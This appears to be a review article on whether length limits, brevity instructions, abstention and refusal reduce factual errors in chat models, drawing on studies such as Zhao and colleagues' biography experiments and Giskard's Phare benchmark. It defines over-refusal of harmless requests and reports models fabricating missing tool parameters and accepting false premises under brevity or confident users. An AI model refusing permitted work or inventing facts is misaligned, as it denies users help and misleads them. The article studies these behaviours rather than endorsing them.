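# Limiting output length and refusal as a safety lever for chat-based language models: evidence and trade-offs

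## Length limits, confident errors and the ways of not answering

A chatbot is a program that replies to written requests in ordinary prose. Nearly all chatbots now run on a large language model, a statistical model trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The replies are fluent and often long, and some contain false statements that usually sound just like the true ones.

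Developers and users can make a chat model's replies shorter. OpenAI's help page on response length gives cost, speed and relevance as reasons to do so, but not accuracy. A shorter reply contains fewer statements that could be wrong, so a length limit (any measure that makes a model produce less text) looks like an easy safety measure. Whether it works depends a good deal on the kind of limit and on what the model leaves out to meet it.

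### How a reply ends

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, one token is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The end-of-sequence token, or EOS, stands for no word and ends the reply when it is selected. The length of a reply is therefore not fixed in advance. The reply can end at any step, though in a well-trained model EOS mostly becomes likely just after a full stop.

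Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, studied what this choice depends on in LLaVA-1.5, an open model that describes pictures. EOS became more likely when they covered a picture with noise, so that less of it was recognisable. It became less likely when they placed a second picture beside the first, or hid the first thirty tokens of the caption from the model. They conclude that the model compares the caption so far with what it can recognise in the picture, and tends to stop once the caption covers it. This finding is about image captions and may not apply when a model draws on facts stored in its weights.

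Ordinary training can teach a model that describes images to keep writing when it should stop. Training raises the probability of each next token in a reference text. The probability of a token y is exp(z_y) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary, where the z's are the model's raw scores, so raising one token's probability lowers all the others, including that of the end-of-sequence token (EOS). If a reference caption continues past the details the model can detect, training discourages the model from stopping where it should. Yue and colleagues left EOS out of the sum wherever the reference text continues and kept the usual rule where it ends. After this training on the full instruction data, the captions were about a quarter shorter. The share of captions that mentioned at least one object not in the picture fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, while the share of objects in the picture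 that the captions mentioned fell slightly, from 77.1% to 74.3%.

### Four ways to shorten a reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a biography of Harriet Penrow, a little-known botanical illustrator invented for this example. With no length limit, the model writes 300 words.

A hard cap sets a maximum number of tokens, and the software that runs the model stops generating at that number. This puts an exact upper limit on length and cost but doesn't change what the model writes before the cut. A hard cap of fifty words (real caps count tokens) therefore yields the first fifty words of the 300-word life, probably ending mid-sentence. Developers set the cap with a parameter called `max_output_tokens` at OpenAI and `max_tokens` at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the highest possible value for the company's flagship as 128,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Stop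 reasons and fallback*, a reference page for programmers, says that a reply that hits the cap carries a different code from one that ended naturally, and advises appending a notice that the text is incomplete. Without the notice, readers can recognize a cut only by a broken sentence, and they won't see one if the cut falls on a full stop.

A brevity instruction is a request in the prompt, such as OpenAI's example "Write a 50-word summary." The instruction is part of the text that the model continues, so it affects every token of the reply. A fifty-word life of Penrow is then a different text, with its own selection of facts and a proper ending. The instruction cannot guarantee the length, however. OpenAI also offers a verbosity setting (low, medium or high), which has much the same effect without any wording in the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes it as a hint to the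 model, with "low" for terse replies and "high" for audits or teaching, and the help page adds that it influences detail but sets no hard limit. Its effect can also vary between models. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, "low" gives proportionally shorter replies on that model than on GPT-5.4.

The wording of a brevity instruction also matters. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends a sample instruction that asks for concise replies and continues, "Keep disclaimers and caveats short". This is sensible advice for a product team but less reassuring for anyone worried about false statements, because caveats mark which claims are uncertain.

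Training a model to give short answers makes brevity its default. Users then do not have to ask for short replies, but they cannot easily adjust the default, and training produces only a tendency toward brevity, not an exact length. Defaults also change between versions. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5 writes longer replies than earlier Opus models. The training method of Yue and colleagues also shortened captions, although it did not reward brevity. The captions became shorter because training no longer penalized the model for stopping.

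A reasoning budget limits the working that many current models write out before the visible answer. Users see little or none of this working. Google lets developers set the budget in tokens for its Gemini 2.5 models, but warns that a model may overshoot or undershoot it. Newer Gemini models take a level such as "low" or "high" instead. OpenAI and Anthropic call their version of the setting "effort". Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The page is not quite consistent about how effort affects the visible reply. It says that effort generally affects all tokens, but its notes on Claude Opus 5 warn that lower effort does not reliably shorten responses, and its notes on Claude Fable 5.2 say that it barely changes reply length. On such models, lower effort may well give the user the same 300 words about Penrow, produced with less working.

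A hard cap usually counts hidden reasoning as well as visible text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that a model may use its whole allowance before writing any visible text, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a developer's post on Google's forum, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an empty reply under a 100-token cap, with the code for reaching the maximum. A 50-token cap on an account of Penrow's life could also produce an empty reply.

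Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a control between a cap and an instruction, for long jobs in which the model calls other software. The model receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens and paces its work to fit, while `max_tokens` remains the enforced limit. If the budget is clearly too small for the job, the model may shrink the task, stop early or decline to start. Unlike a hard cap, which only changes where the text breaks off, a limit shown to the model can therefore change whether it answers.

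### Counting what is wrong and what is missing

To compare the replies about Penrow one needs a unit. An atomic fact is a short statement that carries one piece of information and that a reader can check by itself. Here is a reply to the brevity instruction, exactly fifty words long:

> Harriet Penrow (1871–1934) was an English botanical illustrator who specialised in mosses. Born in Truro, she trained in Edinburgh and worked for local naturalists for most of her adult life. Her plates appeared in several regional floras and later won her a gold medal in London in 1912.

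It contains ten atomic facts: her birth year, her death year, her nationality, her profession, the mosses, Truro, Edinburgh, the naturalists, the floras and the medal. Such counts are partly convention, since a stricter reader could split the medal into its metal, city and year. In this example, nine of the facts are true and one is false, because Penrow trained in London, not Edinburgh.

Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic facts that are correct, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Completeness, or recall, is the share of the wanted or available correct facts that the answer contains. If a full record of Penrow's life holds fifty facts, the short reply has a completeness of 9 out of 50, or 18%. A confident error is a false statement made without any sign of doubt, such as Edinburgh in the short reply.

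The 300-word reply contains forty statements, thirty of them true, so its precision is 75% and its completeness is 60%. One of the ten false statements puts Penrow in Edinburgh, but the reply ends with a warning that sources on her training are thin and that this part may be wrong. The other nine are confident errors. The hard cap keeps only the first fifty words, which contain eight statements, all true except the one about Edinburgh. Because the cap removes the warning, which comes 250 words later, the Edinburgh statement becomes a confident error even though its wording is unchanged.

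These numbers are made up and are not evidence about real models, though published measurements do find that precision falls as long-form factual answers get longer. Real results also depend on the measure. In Yue and colleagues' work, training cut the share of captions with an invented object by about a quarter, but raised a score that checks a caption's atomic facts against the picture only from 87.0 to 88.4.

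### Declining, stopping short and asking back

A model can also leave the request unanswered. Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know or because the question has no answer, as in "I don't know". Such a reply makes no claims about Penrow, so its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero) and its completeness is zero. In partial abstention, the model gives the part of the answer it is sure of and either stops there or flags doubt about the rest. For example, it might give Penrow's dates, nationality, profession, speciality and birthplace, and add that it has no reliable information on her training or career.

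In a safety refusal, by contrast, the model declines because fulfilling the request could cause harm. It might treat Penrow as a living private person and refuse to compile details about her. Since she died in 1934, that would be an over-refusal, which means declining a request that was harmless or that the model could have answered correctly. "I don't know" is also an over-refusal if the model could have given a correct account.

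A model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous or lacks needed information. Suppose there was a second Harriet Penrow, a trade-union organiser, and the user gave only the name. If the user meant the organiser, the 300-word reply is useless, even though thirty of its statements are true of the other Penrow. Factual precision does not measure this kind of mistake. Asking "Which Harriet Penrow do you mean?" would prevent it and add only one message, but asking every time would be tiresome. Anthropic's sample instruction for narrow tasks has the model check in only when different readings of the request would lead to materially different work, as they surely would here.

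Anthropic's API has one code for replies that hit the length cap and another for requests that its safety classifiers block, so a developer can count both automatically. An "I don't know" or a clarifying question is a finished reply, so it would carry the same code as a full biography. The developer has to read the replies, or have a program classify them, to find these.

For a user who wants the illustrator, the replies compare as follows.

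| Reply | False statements | Confident errors | Precision | Completeness | Use to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 10 of 40 | 9 | 75% | 60% | Considerable, if the reader checks it |
| 50 words, by instruction | 1 of 10 | 1 | 90% | 18% | Enough to place her |
| Cut off at 50 words | 1 of 8 | 1 | 87.5% | 14% | Some, but it breaks off |
| Partial abstention | 0 of 6 | 0 | 100% | 12% | Some, with the gap marked |
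| "I don't know" | None | 0 | Undefined | 0% | Little: a reason to look elsewhere |
| Safety refusal | None | 0 | Undefined | 0% | None |
| "Which Harriet Penrow do you mean?" | None | 0 | Undefined | 0% | None yet; the right life may follow |

### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that shorter replies contain fewer errors, even if long replies are just as accurate per statement. If every statement had a 10% chance of being false, independently of the rest, a reply of ten statements would be free of error about 35% of the time and a reply of forty about 1.5% of the time. A person who acts on the whole reply has reason to prefer the shorter one, provided that it still contains what they need.

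The other expectation is that shorter replies leave less room to correct mistakes, qualify claims or ask for clarification. If a user asks why Penrow left Edinburgh, a good reply must first use a sentence to say that she never trained there. Experiments have found that instructions to be brief can raise the error rate on questions with false premises. The warning about thin sources and a question about which Penrow the user means also take up space.

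## Long factual answers: why precision falls as length grows

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long answers are also less accurate per statement. The researchers asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, for biographies of 183 people, some well known and some obscure, and for accounts of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They repeated the same requests, changing only the requested length, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The experiment therefore tests an instruction to be brief, and a hard cap might have a different effect.

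Factual precision fell as the requested length rose. In the biographies, it fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the accounts of other subjects, it started higher and fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%. Both drops are much smaller than the one in the invented case of Harriet Penrow.

With differences this small, the method of checking matters. A program split every reply into atomic facts and checked each one against a Wikipedia page. If the page did not support the fact, the program ran a single Google search and checked the fact against the top five results. A fact that neither source supported counted as an error. Three people with full internet access also judged 786 facts from 18 biographies, and the program agreed with their majority verdict on 89.3% of them.

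The program's verdicts thus differed from people's on nearly 11% of facts, more than the whole drop it measured. Such mistakes could create a drop only if they are more common in long answers. They may be, because long answers probably contain more obscure details, which the web covers badly. *LLMpedia* (2026) gives an idea of how large this problem could be. In that project, a language model writes encyclopedia articles, moving outward step by step from a starting topic. Between the first and sixth steps, the share of claims that no source could settle rose from 4% to 43%, while the share of false claims stayed below 2%. The comparison is loose because the steps lead to more remote topics, not longer answers. Still, Zhao and colleagues would have counted both kinds of claim as errors, so part of their drop may reflect missing evidence rather than false claims.

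### What the extra 400 words contain

The precision of a 500-word answer is an average, and it hides the quality of the added text. Suppose that every 100 words contain ten atomic facts. The measured percentages then give these counts:

| | Facts | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography, 100 words | 10 | 9.45 | 0.55 |
| Biography, 500 words | 50 | 45.25 | 4.75 |
| Other subject, 100 words | 10 | 9.81 | 0.19 |
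| Other subject, 500 words | 50 | 48.45 | 1.55 |

The longer biography has 40 more facts, of which 4.2 are false, so the added text is about 89.5% correct. A user who asks for 100 words instead of 500 avoids 4.2 errors but loses about 36 correct facts, or between eight and nine per error avoided. On the other subjects, the user loses about 28 correct facts per error avoided. Shortening answers is therefore a much better trade-off where the model is weak, though even there most of the facts removed are correct.

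If the short answer has N₁ facts at precision p₁ and the long one has N₂ facts at precision p₂, the added facts have a precision of (N₂p₂ − N₁p₁) / (N₂ − N₁). The 89.5% figure holds for any density of facts, provided it is the same at both lengths, but the error counts change with density. Ten facts per 100 words is probably a little low. In one of the paper's later tests, GPT-4o's biographies contained about 60 facts after the first sentence, which would be at least 12 per 100 words if they ran to 500 words. At that density, the short biography has five fewer errors and 43 fewer correct facts than the long one.

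By the same formula, lengthening a biography from 100 to 200 words adds ten facts at about 90% precision, and lengthening it from 200 to 500 words adds thirty more at about 89%. Nearly all of the decline in precision therefore happens early, and later text is about equally reliable. Cutting a biography from 500 words to 200 would barely improve its accuracy per statement.

GPT-4o wrote each version from scratch, whereas this arithmetic treats a long answer as a short one with text added. Its 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gives February 2010 as the date he became Chief Justice of Andhra Pradesh. The 200-word version gives 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as an error. The mistake is in the date of an event that both versions mention, rather than in added material.

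The difference is larger for a reader who relies on the whole answer. If errors were independent, about 57% of the 100-word biographies would have no errors, compared with less than 1% of the 500-word ones. The real share at 500 words is probably higher, because errors tend to be concentrated in the biographies of obscure people.

### Error propagation and long context

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the drop, all on biographies. The first was error propagation. A model continues its own text, so an early false statement might lead to others that fit it. They turned each biography into a series of zeros and ones, with 1 for every unsupported fact, and computed its autocorrelation:

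r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

x_t is the label of fact t, and x̄ is the error rate of that biography. The upper sum runs over all pairs of facts k places apart, and the lower sum over all facts. If r_k is above zero, errors k facts apart tend to occur together. For neighbouring facts, r_k was around 0.1 in GPT-4o and 0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. For facts further apart, it was close to zero.

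They also planted errors, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's birth date in the opening sentence of his biography, and let GPT-4o continue from there. The planted errors lowered the precision of first sentences from 97.1% to 83.0%. Precision fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in second sentences, and it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, across all the text after the first sentence. This is decent evidence against error propagation, though the planted errors were mild, since a wrong birth date affects the rest of a biography less than a wrong profession would.

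Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, suggest instead that errors in a long answer make further errors more likely. They tested 16 open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 600 topics from Wikipedia. Each model answered five factual questions about a topic separately, then one long question asking for the same five facts. In the long answers, accuracy rose from 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones.

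Differences between topics are a simpler explanation for the streaks. Half of the topics came from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and half from the least viewed. A model that has just given four correct facts is probably writing about a well-known topic, so it is likely to know the fifth fact too. Zhao and colleagues' autocorrelation measure largely avoids this problem because its formula subtracts each biography's own error rate. Their planted errors also avoid it because the person stays the same.

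The second explanation, long context, was that precision might fall because the model has to take account of more preceding text. Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections and scored only the second, which always covered the person's career in 200 words. The first covered early life or personal life and ran from 100 to 500 words. Precision in the career section hardly changed. It went from 92.50% to 92.26% as the section on early life grew to about 400 words, and rose from 92.49% to 92.79% when the first section was on personal life.

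Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that small models' accuracy in long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Part of this drop may come from the questions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from Wikipedia articles. These articles tend to open with the best-known facts, so the fifth question may often have been the hardest. But nearly all the models also did better when they answered the questions one at a time. Both formats asked for the same facts, so that gap cannot be due to the models running out of things to say. Combining several questions in one answer seems to make small models somewhat less accurate, even if GPT-4o could write a long first section without making the next one less accurate.

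### Running out of reliable facts

Zhao and colleagues favour facts exhaustion as the explanation. A model can limit a short answer to facts in which it has high confidence, but a request for more text pushes it toward details in which it has less confidence. They tested this by holding each reply at 400 words and changing the number of topics. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate reply, 400 on their career. In the other, it wrote 200 words on each topic in a single reply, then did the same in a second reply with the topics in reverse order. Both conditions produced 800 words, half on each topic.

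For every pair of topics, replies that covered both were more accurate than replies that covered only one, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, precision was 88.27% with two topics and 86.02% with one. If each half of a 400-word section contains the same number of facts, the second 200 words are only about 84% correct for this pair and about 80% correct for early life and personal life. Since the replies had the same total length, the difference must come from how deeply the model covered each topic.

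This is the best supported of the three explanations, at least for GPT-4o, but the evidence is indirect. Zhao and colleagues could not observe GPT-4o's knowledge, so they inferred from the accuracy of its text that it had run out of reliable facts, a limit they acknowledge. A more direct test would ask for facts about a person one at a time to establish which ones the model can give reliably, then check whether a long biography uses those up before it includes others. Measured accuracy might also fall because the public record runs out before the model's knowledge does. A 400-word account of a minor actor's childhood may need details that nobody has written down, and the checking program would count a true but undocumented detail as false. The tests of context and exhaustion used only GPT-4o, while the autocorrelation test included other models.

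*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) studies a task where the source facts are known. Language models edited doctors' written replies to patients to make them sound more empathetic, and were supposed to preserve the original facts. When the doctor had written fewer than 200 characters, the edited replies contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts as the originals. For originals of more than 600 characters, the ratio was close to one. Most of the models padded the short replies with unsupported material. Mistral's precision was 0.65 on short originals and 0.88 on long ones.

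Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also added facts, but its precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length. The prompts did not specify a word count, so this test does not replicate the biography experiment. It does suggest that a model with little information doesn't have to make up facts, and that the loss of precision from requesting more text will vary between models.

### Newer models and the long-form benchmarks

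Two benchmarks are the most widely used for measuring long factual answers. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) measures the factual precision of biographies written by models. Zhao and colleagues took their 183 names from it. LongFact (Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains thousands of questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, with one set about concepts and another about particular objects, such as people and places.

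OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, includes results on both. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, looked them up on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. The card's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show these error rates per claim:

| Model | Web access | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
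|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| o3 | No | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | No | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | Yes | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | Yes | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Newer models are not always more accurate. *Nature*, quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, reports that both reasoning models did worse than the older GPT-4o on the questions about objects when they had no web access. Web access helped most with biographies, where it cut o3's error rate by about three quarters. This fits the idea that models run out of reliable facts, because a search supplies more of them.

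These rates provide little evidence about the effect of length, because the card's section on hallucinations neither sets a length for the answers nor reports one. If precision falls with length, a model that writes less will score better on a per-claim measure without knowing any more. Benchmarks that score answers against a list of desirable points instead favor longer answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that long answers can raise scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, without being more useful. OpenAI therefore subtracts points from answers of more than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. On the HealthBench version for clinicians, Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the correction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

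The Astra card's section on hallucinations has no LongFact or FActScore results. OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and counted both the answers with any error and those that repeated the reported error. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview report, describes factuality tests that call for short answers. The tracking site LLM Stats lists only one model for *LongFact Objects*. The 2025 figures are therefore still among the most useful for long answers.

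A model's error rate per claim can also be very different from its error rate per answer. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use and found that 0.8% of its claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

More recent studies of length mostly compare answers that happened to be long or short. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) had models and research agents write conclusions on medical evidence. Longer conclusions had lower precision and generally higher completeness, the same trade-off as in the biographies. But precision there means agreement with a reference review, so a true statement that the review leaves out lowers precision.

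*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that the share of one model's responses containing a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. These are rates per response, so they do not show that precision fell. If every claim had the same chance of being false, independently of the others, about six times as many claims in the longest responses as in the shortest would be enough to produce this rise.

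Zhao and colleagues cite a contrary result from Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that when models described images, longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations. These models receive the image as input and may still have plenty to describe in a longer answer, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the one about biographies. None of these newer studies repeats Zhao and colleagues' experiment on a current flagship model, keeping the question fixed and changing only the requested length, so the size of the effect in 2026 is uncertain.

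### When wordiness is a sign of doubt

Long answers can be less accurate even if length does not cause the errors, because a model may both write more and make more mistakes when it is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues rule out this explanation for their result because they set the length themselves, but studies that compare naturally long and short answers cannot do so.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, described such a pattern and called it verbosity compensation. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were one to three words long and told them to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose replies to 29% of the questions on average, and to 50% of those about whole books and film scripts.

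Verbose replies were usually worse. Zhang and colleagues scored replies by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that a reply contained, which if anything favours longer replies. Concise replies still scored about 12 points higher on average across the models and datasets, and 20 points higher on questions about scientific papers. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored nine points higher on the books and scripts when it was verbose.

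The models were also less certain when they wrote more. For open models, uncertainty was measured by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the tokens it writes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a model is unsure, no informative first token stands out, so it begins with something safer, such as repeating the question. That opening would rarely make a complete sentence, so the model would have to keep writing.

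These models were old by 2026 standards, and their verbose replies were often only a few words long, so the finding may not apply to a 500-word biography. A similar pattern appears in longer replies, though. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays and found hallucinations in 97% of the longest fifth of replies. A randomly chosen reply with a hallucination was longer than a randomly chosen reply without one about 78% of the time. Length did not predict hallucinations on narrow questions, where all the replies were short. Hallucinations were also more common in the shortest fifth of replies (59%) than in the next fifth (35%), largely because one model gave short, bad answers.

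A length limit can remove signs that a model is guessing without making the model any surer. When Zhang and colleagues asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit". The correct answer was bunny costumes. The list is a poor answer, but it includes the right animal and shows that the model was guessing. A limit that cut the list off after the first item would leave only "Pig", a confident error.

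Zhang and colleagues instead treated a verbose reply from a weaker model as a signal to discard it and pass the question to a stronger model. With Mistral 7B backed by GPT-4o, the share of verbose replies to the questions about scientific papers fell from 64% to 17%, about half of GPT-4o's own rate.

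## Short answers to questions built on a false premise

A model can shorten a biography by leaving out the facts it is least sure of. This doesn't work for a question built on a false premise, because any direct answer is wrong, however short. A good reply has to reject the premise or admit ignorance.

The main evidence on short answers to questions built on a false premise comes from Giskard, a French company that sells tests of AI systems. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's benchmark, which covers false statements, stereotypes and harmful advice. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public investment bank Bpifrance are partners in the project. Giskard has a commercial interest in finding faults, but it published its prompts, code and some of its questions, so outsiders can check the work.

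### How Giskard ran the test

A language model wrote the questions from material on satirical sites, such as The Onion and its French and Spanish counterparts, and from joking forum posts. People removed the unclear questions, leaving 876 prompts in English, French and Spanish. Le Jeune and colleagues gave these to 17 non-reasoning models from eight developers.

Of these prompts, 446 asked for brevity and 430 did not. The request was usually in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the user's message. The request had four wordings, which asked the model to answer briefly, concisely, in a short manner or "in a few words". The neutral prompts either asked for an answer without mentioning length or had no system prompt. The two groups differ in size, so their questions cannot match exactly, but this probably matters little with more than 400 prompts in each.

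Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged the replies by majority vote. All three were also being tested, so the replies they graded included their own. The grading rules were lenient. If the question was absurd, such as one about the first canine president of the United States, a reply passed if it denied the event, said it did not know of it or labelled a joke as a joke. Other questions were sensible but had a satirical answer, such as "yoga" for the second most common cause of death. A reply to one of these passed unless it presented the satirical answer as fact, even if it was otherwise wrong. The score therefore measures resistance to misinformation, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Some of the questions also have no false premise.

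Model judges tend to favour long answers, which alone could make short replies look worse. Le Jeune and colleagues checked 50 verdicts on replies to concise prompts and 50 on replies to neutral ones, and found three mistakes in each set. Samples of this size could miss a bias of several percentage points, but are very unlikely to miss one of 20 points.

### One question and four replies

One question in the benchmark asks which country "plans to deploy elite units to secure French institutions" if Rassemblement National, the French far-right party, wins the elections. No country has such a plan. *Toward Secure & Trustworthy AI*, Bursztein and Dora's slides about the project, shows a long wrong answer, which the table summarises. The three short replies are invented for comparison.

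| Reply | Text | Verdict under Phare's rules | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | Le Monde and other outlets report that Italy will send Carabinieri units, under a confidential "Colère" plan that President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni agreed | Fail | About five |
| Short and wrong | "Italy." | Fail | One |
| Short and correct | "There is no such plan." | Pass | None |
| Short and unsure | "I don't know of one." | Pass | None |

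The long answer contains more errors, and its real names make it more persuasive, but it also gives a suspicious reader something to look up. The answer "Italy" makes only one false statement, yet both answers count as a single failure.

### Which models gave way

Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse with concise prompts, and the largest drop was 20 percentage points. The paper's appendix lists p-values but not scores, so the scores here come from PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way*. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84% with neutral prompts and 64% with short ones, so its failure rate more than doubled, from 16% to 36%.

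The table below lists the p-values with the overall misinformation scores on Giskard's leaderboard. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompts had no effect. Le Jeune and colleagues corrected theirs for the number of models tested. The last column comes from a separate test in which users stated false claims tentatively or confidently. A confident tone lowered models' rejection rate by up to 15%.

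| Model | Overall resistance | p-value, brevity | p-value, confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.5% | <0.001 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.4% | <0.001 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.4% | <0.001 | 0.171 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4% | <0.001 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.6% | 0.002 | 0.097 |
| Mistral Large | 68.7% | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 0.008 | 0.009 |
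| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.0% | 0.003 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.2% | 0.770 | 0.497 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.4% | 0.369 | 0.118 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 58.7% | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 57.9% | 0.815 | <0.001 |
| DeepSeek V3 (0324) | 55.7% | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.5% | 0.148 | <0.001 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4% | 0.464 | <0.001 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.2% | 0.770 | 0.005 |
| Grok 2 | 40.0% | <0.001 | <0.001 |

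By the p-values, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped significantly under brevity, while DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini did not. The Decoder reported the opposite for all five models.

Brevity significantly affected all eight of the highest-scoring models but only three of the other nine. One likely reason is that if a model seldom rejects false premises, its rejection rate can't fall much. Weaker models may also be worse at following instructions to be brief. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that, on standard benchmarks, the same instruction shortened large models' replies by 60% but small models' by only 15%. A high p-value also doesn't prove that brevity had no effect on a model, because with about 440 replies in each group, chance could easily hide a drop of five points.

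The choice of model still matters more than the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2 differ by about 50 points, while the largest drop from asking for short answers is about 20 points.

### Does a rebuttal need more room?

In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's post on the results, Dora (2025) argues that effective rebuttals generally need longer explanations. A model under pressure to be brief must then either make up a short answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question.

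Lack of space cannot fully explain why models told to be brief leave false premises uncorrected. The five-word reply "There is no such plan" would follow the instruction and satisfy the judges. Even "I don't know of one" would pass. Phare does not require a persuasive rebuttal, which may well need a paragraph.

Dora's point about seeming unhelpful is more plausible. A bare denial can sound curt, and developers train models partly on what people prefer. But a general tendency to please would presumably also make a model give way to a confident user, and sensitivity to brevity often occurs without sensitivity to tone. The three Claude models and two of the Llama models were sensitive to brevity but not significantly to tone. Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 showed the reverse pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the tone test used stated claims and the brevity test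 used questions.

Giskard could use the replies it already has to further test whether lack of space explains the fall in resistance. The paper pools the results for its four brevity instructions, but "in a few words" leaves far less room than "in a concise manner". If lack of space is the cause, resistance should fall much more with "in a few words".

### Two other explanations

Asking for a few words may imply that a short answer exists. "Which country?" already calls for the name of a country, and adding "in a few words" makes that reply even more natural. To reject the premise, the model then has to depart from the kind of answer that both the question and the instruction seem to call for.

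Indirect evidence suggests that the form of a request matters in this way. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small language model. The model answered incorrectly on 18 of 25 prompts that presupposed a falsehood, but on only 3 of 25 when the prompts presented the falsehoods in a different way, which the paper labels "false premise". It answered all 20 control prompts correctly. The paper concludes that the model can correct a falsehood when asked about it but still accept it when a question assumes it. The study tested only this one model and did not vary the length of the replies.

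Phare's test of missing parameters gives similar evidence. In this test, the model can call a tool, an outside program that needs particular pieces of information (parameters). In Dora's example, the tool needs a first name, a surname and an age, but the user gives only the names, so the model should ask for the age. Le Jeune and colleagues found that models tended to make up the missing value instead, and that missing information lowered accuracy more than any other change they made to the requests. The models were not asked to be brief, so they had room to ask for the missing value.

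Half of the tool prompts explicitly allowed the model to refuse or ask the user for missing information, but this did not reliably help. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse with these prompts, while some other models did better on a larger set that included Giskard's private questions. These prompts also gave instructions about formats and conversions, so the permission may not have caused either change.

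The other explanation is that a short reply, such as "Italy", leaves the model no room to correct the error. A longer reply might first describe the party and the election, which could make "no such plan has been reported" a more likely continuation. But the long answer about the Colère plan shows that extra text can also add detail to the falsehood.

The second edition of Giskard's benchmark partly tests whether short answers do worse because they leave the model less text in which to catch an error. It includes reasoning models, which have room to catch errors in their working even when the visible reply is short. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that these models were better at debunking claims that users stated explicitly, but had no statistical advantage over other models on leading questions and subtle false premises. The lack of advantage there counts somewhat against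 the lost-text explanation, although reasoning models also differ from the others in their training.

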